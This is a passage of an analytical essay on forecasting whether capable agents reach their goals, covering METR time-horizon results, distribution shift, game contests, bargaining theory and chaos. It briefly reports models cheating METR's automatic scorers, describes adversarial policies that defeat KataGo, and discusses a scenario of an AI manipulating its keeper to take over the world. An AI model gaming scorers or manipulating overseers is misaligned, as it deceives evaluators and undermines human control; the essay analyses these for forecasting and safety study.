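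Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones available. The results therefore constrained the lower end of its horizon more than the upper end.

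In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks in its suite that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The whole suite still had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. This is because a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

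When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of this range, METR could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. METR also cautioned that measurements at that level are noisy, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* in Faster, Please.

Cheating also complicates these estimates. METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. A model that tricks an automatic scorer passes the test without doing the work. A predictor should therefore count that attempt as a failure when forecasting whether the work will get done, but as a success when forecasting whether the model can get past a scorer.

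METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Results were worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

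The horizon mainly measures skill. METR chooses tasks that people can do and removes tasks with faulty scoring, so f is close to 1 throughout the suite and the curve estimates s. A forecaster can't apply the curve to the chemist's project to stop human ageing, because nobody knows how long that would take a person. Calling it "a task of a hundred thousand hours" already assumes that it is feasible.

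The tasks also don't include opponents. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real ones. None of the original tasks involves other autonomous agents, which METR expects would make tasks harder, and few require careful use of a limited resource. A model that completes week-long software tasks has shown that it can do such work, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the graph is almost no evidence about the large effects people read into it. But the graph can't show how the same model would do if someone were trying to stop it.

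Success also varies widely between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete the company's research tasks. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. METR's curve would give 83% for a three-hour task, assuming a 40-hour horizon and the slope from the earlier example. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI's researchers may have used several models and the slope is only illustrative, but the difference is large. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing.

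OpenAI's breakdown by type of work gives some support to the first part of that argument. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Someone forecasting a particular research task may therefore learn more from its type than from a better estimate of its length.

### A perfect record and a changed environment

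Small samples, noise and selection make all these records hard to interpret. Bellot and colleagues ask what would remain uncertain without those problems. They assume an observer with unlimited data from one environment, including the result of every decision the agent could make there. They also assume that the agent always makes the best decision according to its model of the world, and that this model is accurate about the effects of each decision in that environment.

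In their main example, an AI chooses between two treatments for a disease, here called A and B. Among the original patients, A works for 40% and B for 60%, so the AI chooses B. 40% of these patients have a particular level of blood pressure. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to that level.

Bellot and colleagues write down two models of how the disease works. Both fit everything the observer has seen, but they lead to opposite recommendations for the new patients.

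| | A works | B works |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, under the first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, under the second model | 80% | 40% |

An observer who doesn't know which model guides the AI can't predict which treatment it will choose.

For the 60% of patients whose blood pressure wasn't naturally at that level, the data show how they respond to each treatment at their usual blood pressure, but not how they would respond after a drug had changed it. Each treatment might then work for anywhere from none to all of them. Among the original patients, 40% both had the relevant blood pressure and recovered on B, so B would work for between 40% and 100% of the new patients. The corresponding share for A was 20%, so A would work for between 20% and 80%. Since the ranges overlap, either treatment could be better.

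The first theorem in the paper states exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. In a simple case like this one, where z is the blood pressure level that the drug imposes, the observer can be sure that the AI won't choose A if and only if

P_B(works and z) > P_A(works and z) + 1 − P(z).

The left side is the worst case for B, and the right side is the best case for A. If 90% of the original patients had blood pressure z, and the shares were 70% for B and 30% for A, the inequality would hold because 0.7 is greater than 0.3 + 0.1. Past behaviour is therefore a good guide to new conditions that were common in the old environment. When those conditions were rare (P(z) is small), the observer can seldom rule anything out.

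Watching the AI in several environments narrows the ranges. The paper proves that if the AI learns that something about its environment has changed and the observer has no idea how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much past behaviour they have seen. Partial information about the change doesn't always help. In one version of the example, the observer knows that the new patients are older and that 90% of them have the relevant blood pressure, compared with 40% before, and still can't rule out either treatment. If the AI's beliefs about the original environment are only approximately right, the ranges get wider.

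The AI wants patients to recover and has always picked the better treatment, but this record shows only that its model was right about the original patients. Someone who predicts from goals therefore can't use the record to conclude that the AI will pick the better treatment for new patients, whichever treatment that is. Suppose the first model in the table is true and the AI relies on the second. It will give the new patients A, which works for 20% of them, when B would have worked for 80%. More data from the original patients wouldn't reveal this danger in advance, because both models fit those data perfectly.

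## When strong agents compete with each other

Two companies, each run by an agent far cleverer than the predictor, are bidding for the same mining licence. If stronger agents get what they want, the predictor should give each company, say, a 99% chance of winning. But only one company can win the licence, so their chances can't add up to more than 100%, and these add up to 198%.

Suppose both companies can afford any price and submit sealed bids. Whatever either company bids, the other could win by bidding a pound more, so both goals are feasible and f = 1 for each company. The mistake is in the value assumed for s. Each company finds the winning bid only if the other doesn't, so their skills can't add up to more than 1, however clever they both are.

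Forecasting a contest therefore requires judging how strong the agents are relative to each other and how much strength helps in that contest. In some contests, it doesn't help at all.

### Guessing a coin toss

Game theorists call the guessing game from earlier, in which one player tries to match the other's hidden choice, "matching pennies". Suppose a very strong agent is trying to match an opponent who simply tosses a fair coin. If the agent chooses heads with probability q, its chance of winning is

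q × ½ + (1 − q) × ½ = ½.

The agent's chance of winning doesn't depend on q, so no way of choosing is better than any other. Over 100 rounds, the agent should expect to win about 50, with about a 3% chance of winning 60 or more. A predictor who knows nothing about the agent can make this forecast as well as anyone.

The coin protects the weaker player only if it is fair and hidden. If the weaker player chooses heads 60% of the time, the stronger agent can win 60% of rounds by always choosing heads. People who try to choose at random often fall into patterns, and a strong agent could find subtler patterns than a preference for heads. It could also look at the coin before choosing, which would take it outside the logical game.

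A player who tosses a coin also gives up any chance of exploiting a foolish opponent. And tossing a coin works only because the value of this game is an even chance of winning. In chess, a player who moves at random loses to almost anyone, so a weak player has no comparable protection.

### A crushing victory with 839 draws

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a 1,000-game match between the program and the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 computer championship. With three hours per game and 15 extra seconds per move, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It scored 57.45% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points.

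*AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Chess.com, 2018) reports that AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the other 839. The headline is fair, since AlphaZero won nearly all the games that weren't drawn. But predicting an AlphaZero win before every game would have been wrong 84.5% of the time, while predicting only that it wouldn't lose would have been right 99.4% of the time.

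The forecast "AlphaZero will win" also becomes more reliable as the contest gets longer. If every game has the same chances as in this match, AlphaZero has a 15.5% chance of being ahead after one game, about 79% after ten and over 99% after fifty.

Draws explain most of this. If perfect chess is a draw, as most strong players expect, AlphaZero can win only when Stockfish makes a mistake, and strong opponents make few serious ones. Draws matter less in shogi, or Japanese chess, according to the full paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. AlphaZero won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo.

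The organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online tournament, have had to work around the same problem. Each season ends with a final, normally of 100 games. According to the African Chess Confederation's report on Season 23, the engines became so good that only heavily biased openings could separate them. The organisers therefore start games from positions that favour one side, and the two engines take turns playing that side.

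The table compares AlphaZero's match with three TCEC finals, using figures from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Results are from the winner's point of view.

| Match | Won | Drew | Lost | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero v. Stockfish, 2018 | 15.5% | 83.9% | 0.6% | 57.5% |
| Stockfish v. Leela, Season 14 (2018–19) | 10% | 81% | 9% | 50.5% |
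| Stockfish v. Leela, Season 28 (2025) | 36% | 43% | 21% | 57.5% |
| Stockfish v. Reckless, Season 29 (2026) | 41% | 36% | 23% | 59% |

AlphaZero in 2018 and Stockfish in Season 28 took almost the same share of the points, so the Elo formula gives both a lead of about 52 Elo. But Stockfish's win rate was more than twice AlphaZero's, and its loss rate was 35 times AlphaZero's. To predict how often the stronger side will win, a predictor needs to know the games' starting positions as well as the rating lead.

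In a single TCEC game, the starting position often matters more than the difference between the engines. According to *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), White won five of the last ten games of that final, and the other five were drawn. Stockfish won both games from the same opening in that final, which no engine had done in a final for a long time, but it did so because Leela ran out of time in a drawn position, probably through a bug. In *Stockfish vs Reckless (TCEC Season 29 Replay)*, an informal replay of the Season 29 openings by several engines, White won 50.4% of the first 1,196 games and Black won 1.6%.

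Over a whole final, the bias largely cancels out because both engines play each side. Stockfish has won twelve seasons in a row. In the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), a spectator says he predicted a 60–40 score after watching the first 20 games. The final ended 59–41. He posted this after the final, so it is weak evidence of his foresight, but the forecast would have been reasonable given Stockfish's record.

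### Programs that beat a champion and lose to amateurs

The Elo formula assumes that players can be ranked on a single scale of strength, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C even more reliably. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule and, more surprisingly, so does the board game Go.

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. One of these programs won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although it loses to human amateurs.

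A 97% score implies an Elo lead of about 600 points. That would put the adversary about 600 points above a program that is stronger than every human, so an amateur should have almost no chance against the adversary. No set of Elo ratings can fit all three results.

The adversary wins by luring KataGo into a trap. KataGo's stones form a large ring, and the adversary surrounds it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until the adversary can capture the whole ring with its next move. Human experts have learned to set the same trap without a computer's help, and it works against other superhuman Go programs too. Letting KataGo search longer made it less vulnerable, but the adversary still won 72% of the time when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

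An earlier adversary, trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that chose moves without searching ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed too, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points.

Wang and colleagues relate these results to a player's "exploitability", which is the amount by which the best possible opponent could beat the value of the game against that player. Someone who chooses heads 60% of the time in matching pennies has an exploitability of 0.1, because the best opponent wins 60% of rounds instead of 50%, while someone who tosses a fair coin has an exploitability of zero. A program's record against ordinary opponents doesn't measure exploitability. KataGo's record was superb, but an opponent that searched only for its weaknesses found a very large one.

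The researchers gave their adversaries important advantages. During training, an adversary could play a copy of KataGo as often as it liked and check how KataGo's network would respond in any position, while KataGo didn't learn from its losses. When neither side can practise against a copy of the other, a prediction that the stronger player will win is much more reliable.

KataGo's developer tried to fix this weakness by starting a small share of its training games from positions containing the trap. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The retrained KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary, but a new adversary beat KataGo's strongest network of May 2024 in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another new adversary used a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two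 stones. This adversary won 91% of games against KataGo's strongest network of December 2023, although that network was allowed less search.

For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against one adversary after another for nine rounds. The final version could beat all eight adversaries it had trained against. They then trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 81% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, which was also vulnerable to the ring trap.

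These tests cover networks only up to May 2024, and the defences did make some attacks harder. But the defences worked against the particular attacks KataGo had already faced and failed against variations that a human would find no harder to handle. Anyone predicting that the stronger of two agents will win should first check whether the weaker one has had a chance to study it.

### Why strong agents may still fight

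In most conflicts, the opponents still have some interests in common. Two states that disagree about a border, for example, both lose if they go to war. So even if the predictor can't tell which strong agent will do better, perhaps it can expect them to reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one agent without making it worse for another. If a better deal for everyone existed, agents this capable would presumably find it and agree to it.

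In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon examines how this reasoning applies to war. He imagines two players dividing $100. Either player can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each player on average ($50 − $20). Any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

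In general, let p be the probability that A would win, and let c_A and c_B be the two sides' costs of war, as shares of what is at stake. If A receives a share x, both sides prefer the deal to war when

p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

Fighting causes losses, so this range always contains some deals. The result assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the two sides can divide the stakes, adding a payment if necessary. Fearon thinks most disputes meet the second condition, at least in principle. This raises the question of why rational leaders ever fight.

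His first explanation is private information. If each player is certain of winning, each values war at $80 and won't accept less, but there is only $100 to share. Their estimates of their own chances add up to 2, which is even more contradictory than the 1.98 in the predictor's forecast of the mining licence. With these costs, no split satisfies both players if their estimates add up to more than 1.4.

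Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japan's, and it knew how far its own army had improved.

Perfectly rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so they could end such a disagreement by sharing what they know. But each side has a reason to bluff, since looking stronger might win it a better deal. If Japan had announced that its army was excellent, Russia would have had no reason to believe it. States also keep their war plans secret because an enemy who knows them can prepare.

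Two sides can even agree about who would win and still fight. Suppose that A and B both put the odds at 50–50 and that war would cost A $10. It would cost B either $10 or $40, with equal probability, and only B knows which. A can make one demand:

- If A demands $60, B accepts in either case, because even the B with low costs expects only $40 from fighting.
- If A demands $90, B accepts when its costs are $40 and fights when they are $10. A gets $90 half the time and a war worth $40 the other half, for an average of $65.

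A does better on average by demanding $90, even though this leads to war half the time. Each of those wars is wasteful, because a $60–$40 split would have given A $20 more than fighting and left B no worse off. Powell (2006) describes this as a trade-off between risk and return, in which a state makes war less likely by offering more.

B can't solve the problem by telling A that it would lose little by fighting, because it would say so even if it would lose a lot. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. German leaders had expected some bluster and largely discounted the warning. A state that didn't intend to fight would hesitate to mobilise its army, partly because doing so makes war more likely, so mobilising is more convincing than a statement.

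More intelligence might help A estimate B's costs from other evidence, such as B's spending or earlier behaviour. It would also help B hide that evidence. A predictor who knows only that both agents are very strong can't tell which effect will be larger.

Fearon's second explanation applies even when neither side has secrets. Sometimes both sides would prefer a deal to war, but one of them couldn't be trusted to keep it. Suppose two states, A and B, are disputing 100 square miles of land, and a war would do each of them as much damage as losing 10 square miles. A would have a 70% chance of winning a war today, but B is arming quickly, so next year A's chance will be only 30%.

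Fighting now is worth 60 square miles to A (70 − 10). B would gladly let A keep 65 for good, because B would keep 35 and expects only 20 from a war today. But next year war would be worth 60 to B, so B could demand at least that much, leaving A with no more than 40. If both care mainly about who ends up with the land, A will attack now. Both would be better off if B could bind itself to the 65–35 split, but nothing stops B from breaking its promise once it is stronger.

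The problem in this example is that the two sides have no way to make B's promise binding. Neither has made a mistake, and neither would act differently if it were cleverer. A court that could enforce the agreement would solve the problem, and so would a weapons treaty that B couldn't break in secret. Before predicting an efficient outcome, the predictor has to know whether the agents have a way to make promises binding.

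### A buyer and a seller who can't quite agree

Private information can also prevent friendlier deals. Suppose a painting is worth £40 to its seller and £60 to a buyer. Any price in between would make both better off. But neither knows the other's valuation, so the seller is tempted to ask for more than £40 and the buyer to offer less than £60. If the seller's asking price ends up higher than the buyer's offer, there is no sale.

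Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no rules of bargaining can reliably prevent this. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

- There is one seller, one buyer and one object that they can't divide.
- Each knows their own valuation but not the other's, and learning one valuation gives no information about the other.
- Each valuation could lie anywhere in some range, with no gaps, and the two ranges overlap.
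- Both care only about their average gain, so neither minds taking risks.
- Either can refuse to take part if they expect to lose by it, and no outsider subsidises the deal.

If each trader also plays the best strategy against the other's, no bargaining procedure ensures that the object always ends up with whichever of them values it more. This holds whether they haggle, submit sealed prices or hire a mediator.

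The case where each valuation is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100 shows why. One way to remove the incentive to lie is to charge the buyer the seller's stated valuation and pay the seller the buyer's. Neither trader can then improve their own price by lying. With valuations of £40 and £60, the buyer pays £40, the seller receives £60, and someone else has to provide the other £20. Averaged over all possible valuations, including those where no sale takes place, the subsidy is £100/6, or about £16.67. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller average subsidy would make an efficient deal possible every time.

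Without a subsidy, these two traders can do no better than trading only when the buyer values the painting at least £25 more than the seller does. One way to achieve this is for each to name a price and, if the buyer's is higher, to trade at the average. In equilibrium, a seller who values the painting at £40 asks for £51.67, and a buyer who values it at £60 offers £48.33, so they don't trade.

The traders would miss 44% of the sales that would have benefited them both. But the missed sales are those with the least to gain, so on average the traders still obtain 84% of the total possible benefit. The theorem rules out a guarantee of full efficiency, but it is consistent with a forecast that strong agents will capture most of the gains in a case like this.

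More intelligent traders can't get around the theorem while its conditions hold, because it already assumes that both traders reason perfectly. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, restates one of these conditions as uncertainty about whether there is anything to gain from trading. That condition fails if everyone knows that the seller's valuation is below £45 and the buyer's is above £55, and a fixed price of £50 then always works.

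Myerson and Satterthwaite give another exception. If the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces a sale exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The textbook page *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* notes that the impossibility result can also fail when the traders can exchange any quantity of a good instead of a single object. Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989) found in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* that some ways of trading become more efficient as the number of traders grows. A predictor could therefore reasonably expect less waste in a market with thousands of strong agents than in a private negotiation between two.

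### When a contest is still predictable

A predictor can still be confident about many contests. If one agent is far stronger and the contest rewards strength, the forecast can be almost as good as if there were no opponent. Stockfish will beat a beginner from the normal starting position, even though both are trying to win. The KataGo results are a reason to check whether the weaker player has prepared specifically against the engine, but a beginner who has never studied it has not.

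A large gap in power makes some negotiations predictable too. Suppose A has a 95% chance of winning a war over $100, war would cost each side $10, and both sides know this. War is worth $85 to A, so A won't settle for less. The predictor may not know whether the two sides will fight or settle, but it can expect A to gain at least $85 on average.

If the agents' goals are compatible, the contradiction disappears. Two excellent drivers taking different passengers to the airport can each have a 99% chance of arriving on time, and if their journeys are independent, the chance that both do is about 98%. But the predictor has to check that goals that seem unrelated are compatible in practice. If both drivers need the last space on a ferry to arrive on time, at most one of them can succeed.

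A contest between two very strong agents can be easier to predict than one between two weak agents if the predictor knows the value of the game, meaning the result when both sides play perfectly. In checkers, two perfect players will draw, while either of two beginners might win. A predictor that expects a draw should therefore become more confident when it learns that both players are stronger than it had thought.

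### Hall's claim about competing superintelligences

J. Storrs Hall was much more sceptical in an essay for the Foresight Institute, where he criticised the science-fiction idea of a superintelligence that foresees everything. In E. E. Smith's *Lensman* novels, one predicts five years in advance that a kitten will jump onto a man's lap at the barber's and cause the barber to scratch him. Hall argued that this is impossible, and that in a world with many superintelligences, "no one will be able to predict any detail on which they compete."

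He gave several reasons. Quantum physics makes some events random and prevents anyone from measuring the present exactly. Weather, markets and politics are chaotic, so tiny differences grow into large ones. No general method can work out what a computer program will do without running it, and running it is hard for an agent whose rival has just as much computing power. When two identical chess computers play each other, each can search one move further ahead on its turn than its opponent could on the turn before, so neither can predict the other's moves with certainty.

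These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could predict the kitten, or the exact moves of a game between two superintelligences. Chaos alone doesn't prevent predictions of outcomes, because an agent can correct for surprises along the way, as a driver does when a road is closed. But when two equally strong agents push in opposite directions, each can undo the other's corrections, so Hall was right to see competition as a special difficulty.

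But this goes too far as a claim about "any detail". Players compete over the result of a game, and two perfect checkers players will draw. Even when the result of perfect play is unknown, as in chess, some forecasts are possible. If Hall's identical chess computers play two games and swap colours, each one's expected score is exactly half the points, because nothing favours either. There is also no general method for predicting programs, and planning is hard in general, but neither fact makes every particular case hard.

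Hall's claim is more convincing for contests like the sealed bids for the mining licence. Nobody knows the best bid, and each company has good reason to hide its own. If the companies are equally strong, a predictor can do little better than give each a 50% chance, and may have no idea what the winner will pay. But if both companies want the licence in order to open a mine, and either could open one, the predictor can still expect a mine to open.

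## Obstacles and options the predictor does not know about

Predictors judge whether a goal is feasible from the obstacles and plans they have thought of, and they may have missed some. For example, someone might predict that a mine will open whichever company wins the licence, but that prediction could still fail if the ore lay beneath an underground lake that no survey had found.

The drive to the airport shows three ways this can go wrong. In the first two rows of the table, the passenger believes one road is still open. In the third, he believes the flood has closed every road.

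| What the passenger doesn't know | Does his friend know? | The passenger's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Police closed the last road an hour ago | Yes, from the radio | Too confident that they will arrive |
| A landslide blocked the last road a minute ago | No | Too confident that they will arrive |
| A farmer will let the friend use a private track | Yes | Too confident that they will miss the flight |

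An obstacle can do more harm if the friend doesn't know about it. If he has heard that the police closed one road and he knows another way, he will take it from the start. If he hasn't heard about the landslide, he may sit in a queue for an hour and miss the flight, even though another road would have got them there. An obstacle that neither of them knows about can therefore reduce the agent's skill (s) as well as the chance that the goal is feasible (f).

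### Which mistake is larger

Let h be the chance that something unknown to the predictor blocks every plan the predictor can see. Let m be the chance that the agent has a working plan the predictor can't see. If these are independent, then

f = 1 − h(1 − m) if the predictor can see a plan, and

f = m if it can't.

A predictor who forgot about both possibilities would put f at 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

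Suppose an explorer wants to drive across an unmapped desert. Unknown obstacles are common there and clever alternatives are rare, so we might set h = 0.3 and m = 0.1. The forgetful predictor is then 27 percentage points too high if it can see a plan and 10 points too low if it can't. For an inventor working with familiar materials, we might set h = 0.05 and m = 0.4. The predictor is then 3 points too high if it can see a plan and 40 points too low if it can't.

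Neither overlooking obstacles nor overlooking options is the larger mistake in general. If a plan has 20 steps, each with an independent 2% chance of meeting an obstacle that nobody foresaw, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If the predictor can't see any way to reach a goal, but there are 20 approaches it hasn't considered, each with an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is also about 33%. The first chance rises with the number of steps in the plan, and the second rises with the number of approaches the agent can try.

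### Errors that double every day

Some obstacles are easy to overlook because they aren't visible barriers like a closed road. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), written for the AI futures research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can do. In a chaotic system, small errors in what you know grow exponentially, so you soon can no longer predict what the system will do.

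In pinball, a player uses flippers to stop a steel ball from rolling off the bottom of a table. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works through an example in which the ball bounces between three round posts of radius R = 2 cm, separated by gaps L of at least 5 cm.

1. Picture two possible paths for the ball that start side by side, a tiny distance e apart. They hit the first post at slightly different points.
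2. Because the post is round, the paths leave it in slightly different directions. The angle between them is at least 2e/R.
3. By the time they reach the next post, they are at least L × 2e/R = 5e apart.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 5. If you know the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about 10^−10 m, the error after 12 bounces is

5^12 × 10^−10 m ≈ 2.4 cm.

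This is more than the radius of a post, so you can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next one. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from determining the ball's position much more precisely without making its speed less certain. Even a superintelligence couldn't predict the ball's path for more than about 12 bounces.

Better measurements help only a little. If the errors in a weather forecast double every day, halving the initial error extends the forecast by one day. Since 2^10 = 1,024, measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds about ten days, and measuring a million times more precisely adds about twenty.

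The gain from more precise measurements depends on how quickly errors double. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) traces the claim that nobody can forecast the weather more than two weeks ahead to a 1966 study, in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. At that rate, measurements 1,000 times more precise would add about fifty days. But in the real atmosphere, small errors grow faster than large ones, as Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. Each improvement in measurement therefore adds less than the one before. If the first halving of the error added one day to the forecast and each later halving added half as much as the one before, no amount of precision would add more than two days.

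Heninger and Johnson's claim about chaos still allows some predictions. We can say that London will probably be colder in January than in July three years from now, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular day. In some chaotic systems, though, even the averages change unpredictably.

### Steering instead of predicting

Professional pinball players do far better than one might expect from the calculation. Heninger points out that they catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They mostly avoid the parts of the table where the ball's path is chaotic.

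One reader, commenting on the forum version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, thought Heninger's conclusion about skill was wrong because an agent that can keep intervening doesn't need to predict far ahead. The reader's example was a tokamak, a machine that holds extremely hot gas in a magnetic field for nuclear fusion. The gas is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds without control. The control systems are not very sophisticated, but they adjust the field so quickly that errors don't have time to grow. The reader argued more generally that speed, good predictions and powerful interventions can partly replace one another.

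In the pinball example, correcting the ball's course makes it far easier to control. To make the ball bounce between the posts 100 times without touching it, a player would have to know its starting position to within about 10^−72 m, which is impossible. A player who could see the ball to within 0.1 mm and nudge it back on course after every bounce could continue indefinitely, because the error would grow to only about 0.5 mm before each nudge.

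Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, find that short-run forecasts can partly replace long-run ones in economic decisions if people can adjust their plans over time. A company that can change its order every month doesn't need to know today what customers will buy in three years.

When a goal depends on a chaotic system, the predictor should ask whether the agent can correct its course along the way or must succeed in one attempt. Someone who drops a sealed bottle into the sea off Portugal, hoping it will wash up on a particular beach in Brazil, will almost certainly fail. A sailor heading for the same beach will probably reach it. Nobody can forecast the winds and currents for the whole voyage, but the sailor can check the boat's position every day and change course.

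Goals that allow only one attempt may still be feasible if errors grow slowly. An archer can't correct an arrow in flight, but a small mistake in aim leads to only a small miss.

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) considers a story in which an AI says something that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice, setting off a long chain of events that ends with the AI taking over the world. The paper calls this ridiculous because no intelligence could predict such a chain. That is a good objection to a plan that depends on one remark, but a much weaker one against an AI that talks to people every day and changes its approach according to how they respond.

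The same page suggests that people may be hard to manipulate because parts of the brain are chaotic. But a salesman doesn't need to predict a customer's thoughts an hour ahead, because he can watch the customer's face and try another argument. A reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* accepted that steering works but added that it requires "ongoing intervention". The reader thought that if an AI's influence over someone faded without constant contact, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to escape it.

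Steering also requires a minimum flow of information. If an agent receives b bits about a system at each step, it can distinguish at most 2^b cases, so it can divide its uncertainty by at most 2^b. If errors grow fivefold at each bounce, the agent can keep up only if 2^b is at least 5, which requires about 2.3 bits per bounce. *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* (Kawan, 2020) describes the general version, known as the data-rate theorem.

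These requirements can be modest. By the same calculation, correcting a million separate errors that each double daily would require a million bits a day, which is less data than a typical phone photo contains. For something like the weather, it would be harder to counteract the errors physically, by acting on the atmosphere strongly enough and in enough places.

Kawan also shows that keeping a chaotic system within a region may take less information than its total instability suggests, because some of that instability never carries the system out of the region. For example, a marble rolling around a bumpy bowl may be impossible to track, but keeping it in the bowl takes no information. An agent may therefore be able to achieve a broad goal in a chaotic system even when it can't achieve a more specific one.

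### What a capable agent must have learned

To correct its course, an agent has to know what its actions will do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The model gives the probability of each possible next situation, given the current situation and the action taken.

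The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of situations, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent can get from any situation to any other, and the effects of its actions don't change over time.
- The agent has at least two actions to choose from and doesn't choose between them at random.
- For every goal with up to n stages, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

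An observer could then recover the agent's model from its choices, even though the agent may never have represented its probabilities as numbers. Suppose the observer wants to know the probability p that pulling a lever opens a hatch. The observer asks the agent to press a red or blue button and then pull the lever 100 times. If the agent pressed red, it succeeds if the hatch opens at most 60 times. If it pressed blue, it succeeds if the hatch opens more than 60 times. A capable agent will choose the button that makes success more likely. The observer repeats the offer with numbers other than 60. If the agent switches from blue to red at around 70, then p is about 0.7.

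If P is the true probability of some result, the error in the recovered model is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, so δ = 0.1. For a result that happens half the time, the error is at most 0.105 if the agent can handle goals with 51 stages, and at most 0.053 if it can handle 201. An agent that is good at longer tasks must therefore have a more accurate model. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results could choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

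*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes several of these conditions. Its results cover agents that can't see their whole environment and agents that choose partly at random, although the proof for random choices requires δ to be below one half. The agent also doesn't have to be good at as many goals.

The theorem compares the agent with the best possible agent, so it doesn't show whether a goal is feasible. It does imply that an agent that hasn't learned how an environment works can't reliably achieve a wide range of multi-step goals there, however intelligent it is. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that can't learn a good enough model in advance will have to learn as it goes, and that the speed at which it can interact with the environment limits how fast it learns. The predictor therefore shouldn't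 assume that s is close to 1 in a new environment just because the agent did well in an old one.

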